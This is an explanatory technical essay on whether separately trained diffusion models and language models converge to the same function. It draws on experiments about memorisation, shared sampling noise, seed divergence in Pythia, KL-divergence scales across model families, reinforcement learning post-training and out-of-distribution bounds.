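Gaussian noise can move a training image to any point in the space, so a diffusion model's training loss covers every possible input. Unlike in the zigzag example, the training set leaves nothing undetermined between the examples. A strong form of the convergence claim is therefore true for diffusion models. Any two that reach the lowest possible training loss on the same images compute the same function, whatever their architectures. But that function can only reproduce the training images, so two models that reach the lowest loss on separate datasets produce entirely different pictures.

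In practice the loss hardly constrains the denoiser far from the training images. In the one-pixel example at $\sigma=0.1$, an input at 0 gets about $4\times10^{-22}$ times as much weight as an input at 1, so a network can be far from $D^*$ at 0 with almost no increase in loss. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) concludes that any novelty in what diffusion models produce comes from failing to optimise the training objective perfectly.

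In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) argue that large diffusion models don't memorise their training images mainly because training stops early. They cite two 2025 studies in which the number of training steps before a model started to memorise grew in proportion to the size of the dataset. For a large dataset, this is more steps than anyone trains for. Other researchers point to networks too small to store their data, to large learning rates that keep training away from sharp minima, and to the architecture. In their own experiments on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10, Marion and Wu found that larger datasets delayed memorisation and larger networks brought it forward. They consider the reason large models don't memorise essentially settled, and think the open question is what the models learn before memorisation would start.

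### From memorising to agreeing

The clearest evidence about what image generators learn comes from Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They reduced the photographs in CelebA, a collection of celebrities' faces, to 80 by 80 pixels and removed near-duplicates. They then trained pairs of denoisers on non-overlapping sets of one to 100,000 images. Each denoiser was a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then expands it again, and had 7.6 million weights.

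| Images in each training set | What the two networks produced from the same noise |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of their own training images |
| 1,000 | Images close to a training image, with some regions distorted |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical faces that resembled neither training set |

With 100,000 images, denoising error was also the same on training and test images at every noise level. The number of images needed depends on the architecture, the type of image and its size. For bedroom photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, 20,000 per network were enough. Larger pictures required more, but not in proportion to the number of pixels.

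Dense coverage can't explain why the networks agree, since even in 16 dimensions 100,000 points give only about two per axis. Limited capacity probably helped prevent copying, since 7.6 million weights are far too few to store 100,000 such pictures. But two networks that don't memorise their training images could still learn different functions.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the agreement to inductive bias. They analysed how small changes in the input affect the output, and found that the networks keep wave-like patterns that follow the contours and smooth areas of the picture and suppress the rest. This bias suits photographs, but when the researchers rearranged the pixels of every face in the same random way, the networks removed noise much less well, even though an optimal denoiser could undo the rearrangement and do as well as before.

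The bias can also produce errors. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on a single face at different brightness levels, it kept some of the wave-like patterns, although an optimal denoiser would have removed everything except that face. Two such networks could therefore agree and both be wrong. The researchers allow for this by defining generalisation as near-zero variation in the learned function across training sets, which does not measure how close that function is to the optimal one.

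The two networks did not always agree at 100,000 images either. From some starting points, they followed similar paths until about halfway through sampling, then diverged and produced different faces.

### How much comes from shared noise

In the experiments on faces, the sampler added fresh noise at every step, and both networks received the same sequence of it. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) tested the effect of sharing this noise in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, using the published networks trained on 100,000 faces. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for images that are identical except for overall contrast and around 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged 0.91 when the runs shared the injected noise and 0.02 when they didn't. When the injected noise was shared, using different starting noise lowered the similarity only from 0.93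 to 0.89.

With this sampler, the starting noise has little influence on the final picture. The noise injected during sampling mattered most in the middle steps. Replacing the first or last fifth of that noise changed the result less, because early on the denoisers' estimates all look like a blurry average face, and by the end the main features are settled.

Emmerling and colleagues also trained two networks on separate sets of only 500 butterfly pictures, and the networks produced similar images from a shared noise sequence. This is a reason for caution about the similarity scores, because a sampler that brings different starting points together may also hide small differences between two denoisers. Similar pictures therefore don't prove that the denoisers match everywhere.

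Shared noise alone doesn't explain the agreement, because two networks that computed unrelated functions would not generate the same face from it. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also used a deterministic sampler, which injects no noise, with the two networks trained on 20,000 bedroom images each, and the networks again produced nearly identical images.

### Agreement across architectures

In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) also used deterministic samplers, in a much broader comparison. The models were all trained on the same dataset, CIFAR-10, but differed in architecture, training loss, noise schedule and sampler. For each pair of models, they generated images from the same 10,000 noise patterns and calculated the share of image pairs whose similarity exceeded 0.6, as measured by a network designed to detect copied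 images.

Among seven widely used models, including U-Nets and a transformer, the least similar pair scored 0.7, meaning that three in ten noise patterns gave images that failed the similarity test. The lowest score was 0.68 when the test instead required an average pixel difference below 15 on a scale of 0 to 255. Pairs with similar architectures scored higher. These results support Betker's observation that convolutional and transformer generators produce the same images, although the match was incomplete.

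Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the training set and found high agreement between models when it was either small or large. With few images, the models matched the closed-form denoiser $D^*$ and therefore each other. Agreement fell as the dataset became too large for the models to memorise, then rose again once the models started producing new images. High agreement between models trained on the same data can therefore come from memorisation, so experiments with separate data are more informative.

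They also trained a model on 50,000 images generated by another model with the same architecture, and the two scored 0.80. The second model was trained without any real photographs, so a developer could largely copy a private model's noise-to-image function from its outputs alone. This is weaker evidence that either model had learned the distribution of real photographs, because a very crude model can pass the same test. Levine and Weiss trained one linear denoiser on faces and a second on the first one's output in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026). The two generated very similar images, although linear denoisers produce poor faces.

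Other kinds of image generator generally don't show this agreement. Zhang and colleagues found little of it among generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders, which turn a random vector into an image in a single pass. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) explain why in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*. Rotating the random vectors before they enter such a network changes which image each vector produces but not the overall distribution of images, and training doesn't favor any particular rotation. In a diffusion model, the pairing of noise with images isn't arbitrary in this way, because the noise has the same pixels as the images and the data distribution determines the optimal denoiser at every noise level.

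Models that build an image piece by piece make a series of random choices, rather than starting from one noise pattern as diffusion models do. They may learn the same distribution, but there is no obvious way to get "the same" image from both, so Betker's observation about them is harder to test.

Agreement scores between U-Nets and transformers also dropped notably when Zhang and colleagues used the models to fill in missing parts of pictures, though models of the same type still agreed with each other. The researchers suggest two possible causes. The method they used to fill in pictures depends on both the denoiser's output and how that output changes with its input, and it gives the denoiser inputs unlike those used in training.

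### What the mean and covariance explain

Wang and colleagues split FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, into two sets of 30,000 images, reduced the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, and trained a U-Net and a transformer on each set. All four networks produced similar faces from the same noise. The images generated by networks trained on different sets were closer to each other than to the nearest training image.

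They then compared the networks with the best linear denoiser. It depends only on the mean image $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the pixels vary together:

$$D(x;\sigma)=\mu+\Sigma(\Sigma+\sigma^2I)^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

An image can be described by its principal components, the independent patterns of variation that $\Sigma$ defines. In faces, broad components such as the outline of the head have the most variance, and fine details have the least. The denoiser multiplies a component with variance $\lambda$ by $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$. At $\sigma^2=1$, it keeps 80% of a component with variance 4 and 1% of a component with variance 0.01.

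For this denoiser, the deterministic sampler has an exact solution, which rescales each component of the starting noise to that component's standard deviation in the data and then adds the mean image. The linear predictors from the two sets generated almost identical images, which resembled the networks' faces. Two random sets of 30,000 faces have nearly the same mean and covariance, so anything a network learns from these statistics will be nearly the same.

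The covariance matrices still differ a little, and Wang and colleagues worked out how this affects the denoiser. Let $v$ be a direction in image space with length 1, let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the $k$-th component, and let $u_k$ be the size of $u$ along it. Across random training sets of $n$ images, the variance of the linear denoiser's output in direction $v$ is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}\big[v\cdot D(x;\sigma)\big]\approx\frac{\kappa^2}{n-m}\;q(v)\;q(x-\mu),\qquad q(u)=\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k\,u_k^2}{(\lambda_k+\kappa)^2}.$$

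Here $\kappa$ is an effective noise variance, slightly larger than $\sigma^2$ because the data are limited, and $m=\sum_k\lambda_k^2/(\lambda_k+\kappa)^2$ is roughly the number of components with $\lambda_k$ well above $\kappa$. The formula assumes the mean is known. As before, the expected squared difference between two models trained on independent sets is twice the variance.

Each factor has a separate meaning:

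- The fraction gives the effect of dataset size. For large $n$ it falls like $1/n$, so ten times as many images cut the squared disagreement to about a tenth.
- The factor $q(v)$ gives the effect of direction. For a single component it equals $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)^2$, which is largest when $\lambda=\kappa$. At $\kappa=1$, a component with variance 1 gets 0.25, while components with variance 100 or 0.01 both get about 0.01. The denoisers therefore disagree about broad features at high noise levels and about fine details at low ones.
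- The factor $q(x-\mu)$ gives the effect of the input. Noisy images that lie far from the mean along the high-variance components cause more disagreement.

A similar formula for the final images predicts that models trained on separate data start to agree on broad features when their datasets are still fairly small, but need many more images to agree on fine details.

Deep networks follow this pattern only partly. Wang and colleagues trained U-Nets and transformers on sets of 300 to 30,000 images. With up to 1,000 images, the networks largely copied their training data, which a linear denoiser cannot do. With 3,000 or more, they generalised, and their images moved closer to the linear prediction as the sets grew. As predicted, the broad features came to agree first, while differences in finer details stayed the same or increased over the same range.

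For U-Nets trained on 30,000 larger images of faces, the theory's prediction of which starting noises would cause the most disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the actual differences. This is well above chance for a prediction that uses only the covariance and size of the dataset, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The networks also disagreed far more than the linear formula predicts. The mean and covariance therefore explain much of the similarity between the networks' images, but not most of the differences.

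To test whether agreement requires shared statistics, Wang and colleagues sorted the faces by their second principal component and trained networks on 3,000 images from the bottom, middle or top of the range. These networks agreed less than networks trained on two random sets of the same size, especially when one had the bottom images and the other the top. The same happened with 10,000 images. The explanation predicts this, but sorting the faces changes more than their mean and covariance, and models that learned each set's distribution perfectly would also disagree. A sharper test would match the mean and covariance of two sets but make them differ in other ways.

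Further training can make models trained on separate data agree less, even as it brings each closer to the optimum for its own training set. When Wang and colleagues trained U-Nets for 250,000 steps instead of 50,000, the generated images first approached the linear prediction and later drifted away from it. As they drifted, networks trained on separate sets agreed less.

### Disagreement at low noise levels

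Two networks can produce similar final pictures and still differ in the last stages of denoising. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated the CelebA experiment with two separate sets of 100,000 faces, but started from clean photographs with a little noise added. The directions in which the two networks changed each picture were nearly the same at $\sigma=1$, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.55 at $\sigma=0.001$. At low noise levels, the two networks' results also moved further apart with each denoising step, although they still looked alike.

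If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, which is too little to see. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a similarity of 0.55 is far more than two unrelated directions would have. Both networks also did badly at this task. At $\sigma=0.05$ the denoiser barely brought the picture closer to the original, and at lower noise levels it moved the picture further away. The training procedure may be part of the reason, since Kadkhodaie and colleagues say that theirs gives little emphasis to small noise levels.

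The difference does matter for the claim that two networks have learned the same probability distribution. Kadkhodaie and colleagues prove a bound on the KL divergence between the true distribution of images and a model's:

$$\mathrm{KL}\le\int_0^\infty\big(\mathrm{MSE}(D,\sigma)-\mathrm{MSE}(D_{\text{opt}},\sigma)\big)\,\sigma^{-3}\,d\sigma,$$

where $D_{\text{opt}}$ is the optimal denoiser for the true distribution. Because of the factor $\sigma^{-3}$, a given amount of excess error at $\sigma=0.01$ counts a million times as much as at $\sigma=1$. Two models can thus draw nearly the same face from the same noise and still give that face very different probabilities. Low-noise differences could also matter to people who use denoisers to clean up medical scans or to remove small, deliberate changes meant to fool a classifier.

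### When small changes to the architecture matter

With little training data, small design choices can greatly change the generated images. Levine and Weiss trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and generated images from the same starting noise. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times, produced fairly realistic new faces. A version with four shrinking stages mostly copied training images, and one with only two produced badly distorted faces. A version with fewer channels produced blurry images, and one that treated opposite edges of the image as neighbours placed facial features without regard to their normal positions.

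These results are compatible with the agreement that Zhang and colleagues found, because 1,000 images is close to the point where networks stop memorising. A small increase in capacity can make a network start copying again, and the data do little to determine what the networks that don't copy will produce. The same changes might matter much less with 100,000 images.

But more data can't remove every such difference. Levine and Weiss prove that a linear denoiser always generates a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of its training data. For a denoiser that is a polynomial of degree $d$ in the pixel values, the generated distribution depends only on averages of products of up to $2d$ pixel values. So if the real distribution isn't Gaussian, a linear denoiser and a more flexible one can converge on different distributions even with unlimited data. Two architectures are sure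 to agree in the limit only if both can represent the optimal denoiser and both learn it in training.

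## Language models from different seeds, sizes and developers

A diffusion model that fits its training images perfectly can only reproduce them, and language models have a similar problem. Nearly every long passage in the training text occurs only once, so a model that reproduces the text word for word would have the lowest training loss. It would do badly on new text, because people continue the same opening in different ways. Developers therefore judge language models by their loss on text the models haven't seen, which no model can reduce to zero.

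The measure is log loss averaged over the tokens in a test set, also known as log-perplexity, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). The lowest possible average is the entropy of the text, which is how unpredictable each token is given everything before it. For example, if the only two possible next tokens are equally likely, no model can average less than $\ln 2\approx0.69$ on that token. A model's loss is the entropy plus its excess loss.

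For language models, then, the convergence claim has to be about models whose loss is close to the lowest possible. Nobody knows what that minimum is, but it can't be higher than the lowest loss any model has reached, which fell a lot in 2026.

### How far models are from the floor

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models, which are its models before any later training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. OpenAI measured the losses on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

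In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The reason is disputed. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) says the measurements may be flawed because the test set is small and the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how the models divide text into tokens.

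The flat stretch before the drop in loss matters more to the convergence claim than the cause of the drop. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. The later drop showed that the models had not been near the lowest possible loss, even though the curve was flat.

GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904, so if its tokens are comparable with those of the model with a loss of 0.76, its excess loss was at least 0.144 nats per token. If two models each had an excess loss of 0.144, Pinsker's inequality would allow an average total variation distance of up to 0.54 between them. The 0.76 model may also be well above the floor, since Pachocki expects further gains as models reach 0.68 to 0.70.

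Published losses also can't show whether two companies' models are equally close to the floor. Anthropic released its own curve in December 2026, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). But each company tests on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains in a summary of Kaplan's post. Researchers have to compare language models' predictions directly to find out whether the models agree.

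### Five seeds of the same model

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of copies of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. The PolyPythia project had trained ten copies at each of several sizes, changing only the seed. Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten seeds (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9) at five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). They ran every copy on the same 4,662 tokens from the Pile's validation set. At each position they calculated the KL divergence between two copies' next-token probabilities, then averaged it over positions and pairs of seeds. They repeated this at points throughout training, from the starting weights to step 128,000.

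The copies did not steadily grow more alike. Training went through four phases:

| Phase | Training steps | What the models' predictions look like | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Up to about 16 | Every token is about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Probabilities match how common each token is, whatever the context | Falls steeply |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Predictions start to depend on context | Rises steeply |
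| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Predictions make more use of earlier parts of the text | Falls slowly in larger models, mostly levels off in the smallest |

Copies of a language model trained from different seeds all learn early how often each token occurs, because this is the easiest thing to learn from text. Token frequencies have only one correct set of values, so the copies' predictions become more similar. The copies then begin to use context, each in a different way.

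The last phase starts at about the time the models get better at using distant context. Other researchers have linked that ability to induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also stabilise training, but their only evidence is that the two changes coincide.

In the last phase, the larger the model, the faster its copies moved back together. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they began, and Fehlauer and colleagues conclude that these never reach a shared solution. Returning to the starting level is a poor result, because untrained copies have learned nothing and agree only in giving every token nearly the same probability.

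A test with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences gave broadly the same pattern. So did MultiBERT, a set of models that fill in missing words, although its earliest saved copies come too late in training to show the first two phases. One weakness is that the learning rate may affect the timing of the early phases, because it is still rising from a low starting value when the fastest changes happen.

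### Frequent and rare words

Convergence varies widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. Copies of a model end training close together on frequent tokens but further apart than they started on infrequent ones. They converge more on function words such as "the", "she" and "must" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. In the 410-million-parameter models, the copies end no closer together on nouns than they started, though they converge somewhat more on verbs.

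In one sample, the divergence ranged from 0.013 for "ptions", which usually completes a word that is already obvious, to 2.87 for "LEY", probably part of a name in capitals. A typical token had a divergence of about 0.41.

Tokens that are very easy for the finished model to predict also have low divergence between seeds, because copies that all give the right token a probability near 1 must agree. Among other tokens, predictability makes little difference. Tokens to which the model gives a probability of about a half have roughly the same divergence as tokens to which it gives less than 1 in 250.

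Models probably agree more on common words because the training data contain more evidence about them. A training set with billions of tokens contains "the" in almost every kind of context but may contain a particular surname only a few times. Predictions about rare words therefore depend more on inductive bias and chance. As a result, a small average divergence between models could hide large disagreements about names, technical terms and anything else that is rare in the data.

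### How models can improve while moving apart

The loss of the Pythia models fell throughout training, so each copy was still getting closer to the true distribution of text during the phase in which the copies diverged from each other.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two equally common contexts, A and B. The next word is always "yes" in A and always "no" in B. Two models begin by giving each word 50% in both contexts. One learns A first and the other learns B first, and then each learns the context it missed:

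| Stage | Model 1 gives the right word | Model 2 gives the right word | Loss of each | KL divergence between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A 50%, B 50% | A 50%, B 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Middle | A 90%, B 50% | A 50%, B 90% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| End | A 90%, B 90% | A 90%, B 90% | 0.11 | 0 |

Both models' losses fall at every stage, but the divergence between the models rises before it falls. They disagree most when each has learned about half of what there is to learn and the two halves differ.

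This doesn't conflict with the theorems about near-optimal predictors. Excess loss limits how much two models can differ, but models with loss well above the minimum may differ by much less than that limit. As training lowers the limit, their actual disagreement can rise while staying below it. Optimality forces models to agree only near the end of training, and models that stop improving in the middle stage continue to differ. This may happen to the smallest Pythia models, which have too few parameters to learn everything the larger ones do.

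### A scale for differences between models

Fehlauer and colleagues compared probabilities one token at a time, which works only if the models divide text into the same tokens. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, avoided this by comparing the probabilities that models give to whole passages. They used 10,000 passages from the Pile, averaging 972 bytes each. (A byte is about one character of English.)

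For models $p$ and $q$, let $D(x)=\ln p(x)-\ln q(x)$ be the difference between the log probabilities they give to passage $x$. The method estimates the divergence from how much $D$ varies from passage to passage:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}_x\big[D(x)\big].$$

Dividing by the average length in bytes and converting from nats to bits gives bits per byte. For comparison, Kishino and colleagues estimated the entropy of the text at about 0.71 bits per byte. This is the lowest average loss of any model they tested, so the true entropy may be lower.

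| Comparison | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Same training run, 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Different seeds, Pythia with 410 million parameters | About 0.1 |
| Different sizes of Pythia, 410 million to 6.9 billion | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| Before and after rounding the weights to 8 bits | 0.44 (median) |
| Random pairs from the same model family | 0.95 (median) |
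| Random pairs from all families | 2.2 (median) |

A difference of 0.1 bits per byte between seeds is about 14% of the text's entropy. Whether that is small depends on the use. At roughly four bytes per token, it is about 0.28 nats per token, so two copies' next-token probabilities may often look similar. But the difference adds up over a passage. By the formula above, the ratio of the probabilities two copies give a 972-byte passage typically varies by a factor of about 110,000 from one passage to another.

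Changing the size of a Pythia model changed its predictions more than changing the seed did. The smallest and largest of the five models were 1.7 apart. The models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters were 0.28 apart, while those with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion were 0.21 apart, although both steps multiply the size by about 2.5. This suggests that extra size matters a little less as models grow, but two steps are weak evidence for a trend. Vyas and colleagues found close agreement between networks of different widths, but they trained theirs on much smaller datasets and varied only the width.

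Kishino and colleagues also tracked the weights and outputs during training. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the weights moved almost like a random walk, with their squared distance from their position at step 120,000 growing in proportion to the number of steps elapsed. The outputs changed much less. Over ten times as many steps, the divergence in outputs grew by a factor of only about 1.4 for the 410-million-parameter model and 2.1 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The function therefore stabilizes long before the weights do, at least within a single run.

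The larger numbers in the table should be read with caution. Half the variance approximates the KL divergence well when two models are close, but a few unusual passages can dominate the variance when they aren't. For example, suppose two models give the same probabilities to 99% of the passages, but one has memorised the remaining 1% and the other gives those passages typical probabilities. The formula gives about 1.7 bits per byte, although the models' average losses differ by only 0.007. This may also partly explain why rounding a finished model's weights, which developers routinely do to save memory, appears to change the model four times as much as a new seed does, though that comparison also involves different models. The order of the rows is more reliable than the exact ratios between them.

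### Seeds that went wrong

The figure of 0.1 for different seeds comes from Kishino and colleagues' main comparison, which excludes two of the nine PolyPythia seeds at that size. Seeds 3 and 4 had sudden spikes in training loss and ended as outliers in performance. Their predictions were also far from those of the other seven seeds, which were all close to one another. Kishino and colleagues also removed 300 of the 10,000 passages, on which the models' probabilities jumped erratically during training.

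Two of nine runs failed to converge with the rest, although they had the same architecture, data and number of steps. Excluding them is reasonable when the aim is to find the typical difference, but they count against the claim that any two models trained on the same data converge. A developer would probably notice a loss spike and restart the run from an earlier point, so some of the agreement between finished models comes from developers discarding failed runs.

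The outliers also affect the four-phase study by Fehlauer and colleagues, which included seed 3. Four of its ten pairs of 410-million-parameter models therefore include a model that trained badly, so the study's largest models probably converge more than the published average indicates.

### Models from different developers

Random pairs of models from all families were 2.2 bits per byte apart, against 0.95 for pairs from the same family, such as Llama 3 or Mistral. Models from different developers differ in training text, architecture, size and fine-tuning, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these. Even if memorised passages inflate both figures, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that all large language models are approaching a single function.

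Yet users often find that chatbots from different companies give much the same answers. This can happen even when the models' probabilities are far apart, because an answer depends mainly on which responses are most likely. Two classifiers, for example, can both label a picture "cat" when one gives that label a probability of 51% and the other 99%.

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that a broad set of generative models gave a much narrower range of responses to creative prompts than people did. Li and colleagues warn that similar models could repeat the same mistakes and biases everywhere, and that systems combining several models depend on differences between them. Someone who gets the same answer from three chatbots has less evidence than three independent opinions would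 provide.

Models can also agree for reasons other than being close to the optimal predictor. A model that predicted human text perfectly would give as wide a range of responses to creative tasks as people do. If several models all give a narrower range, something other than closeness to the optimal predictor must explain why they differ from human text in the same way.

### Shared text or shared methods

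One possible reason that models from different developers are similar is that they train on much of the same text. Li and colleagues note that GPT, Llama and PaLM all trained on Wikipedia, books and parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Another possible reason is that developers use similar methods and give their models similar tasks.

To separate these causes, the Duke University team trained pairs of small models and controlled how much their training data overlapped. They measured how similar the models' internal representations were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Because they didn't measure the similarity of the models' outputs, the results are indirect evidence about whether the models compute the same function.

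The similarity between two small language models trained on Shakespeare was about 0.80 when they had no training passages in common and about 0.87 when they shared all of them. As with the image generators trained on separate sets of faces, models trained on different samples from the same source were nearly as similar as models trained on the same sample.

Sharing the kind of text mattered more. In another experiment, each model trained on up to three collections, such as children's stories, computer code and Shakespeare, and the team varied how many the two models shared. On text from collections that neither model had seen, similarity rose from about 0.58 with no shared collections to nearly 1 when all were shared. Models that shared more collections also shared more passages, but the Shakespeare result suggests that the shared passages explain only a small part of the increase.

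In an experiment with image classifiers, networks trained on the same pictures were much less similar when they learned different tasks. Every picture contained a coloured shape and a digit. When one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, their similarity was close to zero. When both learned to name the shape, the digit and the colour, it was about 0.65.

These results suggest that two companies don't need to train on the same web pages to end up with similar large language models. Most of the similarity may come from training on similar kinds of text and on the same task, predicting the next token. But the models in the study were very small, and the two models in each pair always had the same architecture, so the study can't show how much architecture matters. Betker's proposed bet would test that more directly, because it varies the architecture as well as the text.

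### What later training does to agreement

Companies train base models further before releasing them as chatbots. A growing part of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well.

Critics argue that the convergence claim doesn't extend to reinforcement learning. Two developers can pretrain on the same text, but in reinforcement learning each model trains on its own outputs, so two runs that start slightly apart soon learn from different data. Early differences can then compound, much as two copies of an advertising model diverge when each learns from the ads it showed.

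In the extreme case, suppose a question has two equally good answers and a model starts by giving each with a probability of 50%. Every answer it gives earns the same reward and becomes a little more likely. This may work like Pólya's urn, a classic example in probability. The urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. If training works the same way, two runs' probabilities of giving the first answer would differ by a third on average, however long they trained. Two models that learned from a fixed dataset with equal numbers of both answers would both approach 50%.

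Practical methods weaken this effect, usually by rewarding an answer only for doing better than the model's average. The underlying difficulty is that reward alone, unlike log loss, doesn't always have one best set of probabilities. When two answers earn equal rewards, every mixture of them is equally good.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, which restores a unique optimum. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $r(x,y)$ the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ the strength of a penalty on the KL divergence from $\pi_0$. The best model is then

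$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

When rewards are equal, the probabilities stay the same as they were after pretraining. Two developers with the same starting model, rewards and penalty would therefore have the same target, although training might not reach it.

A weak penalty makes the target very sensitive to the rewards, so a small difference in what two developers reward can lead to almost total disagreement between their models. Suppose that the starting model gives each of two answers a 50% probability, and that one developer's scoring system rates the first answer 0.1 higher than the second, while another developer's rates it 0.1 lower. The best models under the two systems give the first answer probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5%, respectively, at $\beta=1$, but 99.3% and 0.7% at $\beta=0.02$. Reinforcement learning should bring developers' models closer together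 on tasks with a single correct answer that a program can check, because every developer then rewards the same thing.

An OpenAI employee who posts on X as roon wrote that a new reinforcement learning seed gives a model a slightly different personality, even if the dataset stays the same. According to roon, the company tries to limit such changes because people grow attached to particular models, but finds it hard to reproduce a personality. Runs are likely to differ in tone and manner because many styles can earn about the same reward. But the evidence is one person's account and includes no measurements.

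Evidence from 2026 shows that later training can change a model considerably without changing its pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The two had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. oaoage reports a similar pattern for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

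Open-weight reasoning models can also differ in capability when their base models have the same loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that with base-model loss held fixed, capability has risen about 52% as fast as it has for the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). The estimate was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other pretraining data.

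These comparisons show that a finished model's behaviour can't be predicted from its pretraining loss, and that the pretraining text alone is unlikely to determine it. They don't show that reinforcement learning makes separate runs diverge, because the models also differed in their training methods and release dates. To measure that effect, researchers would need to run reinforcement learning several times from the same base model, with the same tasks and rewards but different seeds, and compare the resulting models' answers on questions with one correct answer and on questions with many acceptable ones.

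## Inputs the training data does not cover

Two functions can agree with probability 1 on the data distribution and differ on every input outside it. Let all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and compare $f(x)=x$ with

$$g(x)=x+\max(0,x-1)+\max(0,-x).$$

A small ReLU network can compute either $f(x)=x$ or $g(x)=\max(0,x)+\max(0,x-1)$. These functions are equal from 0 to 1, so no amount of data from that interval can distinguish them, and their average disagreement over the data distribution is zero. But at $x=3$ they give 3 and 5, and at $x=-2$ they give $-2$ and 0.

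### How much agreement carries over

Agreement partly carries over if the new inputs are of the same kinds as the old ones and only the proportions change. Let $p$ be the density of the data distribution $D$ and $p'$ the density of a new distribution $D'$. Let $\delta(x)$ measure how much two models differ at $x$, for example 1 if their labels differ and 0 if they match. Then

$$\mathbb E_{D'}[\delta(x)]=\mathbb E_{D}\Big[\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}\,\delta(x)\Big]\le W\,\mathbb E_{D}[\delta(x)],\qquad W=\sup_x\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}.$$

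When the input distribution changes, the rate at which two classifiers disagree can grow by at most the largest density ratio, which is the largest factor by which any input becomes more common. If they disagree on 0.1% of the old inputs and no input becomes more than 100 times as common, they disagree on at most 10% of the new ones.

This is the limiting case of a family of bounds in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012). Another bound in the family uses the ratio's average under $D'$ instead of its maximum. For labels, the new disagreement is at most the square root of the product of that average and the old disagreement. With an average ratio of 2, the classifiers above differ on at most 4.5% of new inputs, even if a few inputs have become thousands of times more common.

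Mansour and colleagues also show that their bounds are nearly tight. For example, if every input on which the two classifiers disagree becomes exactly 100 times as common, and all the others become slightly rarer, no ratio exceeds 100 and the disagreement rises to exactly 0.1. A better guarantee would therefore require knowing where the models disagree.

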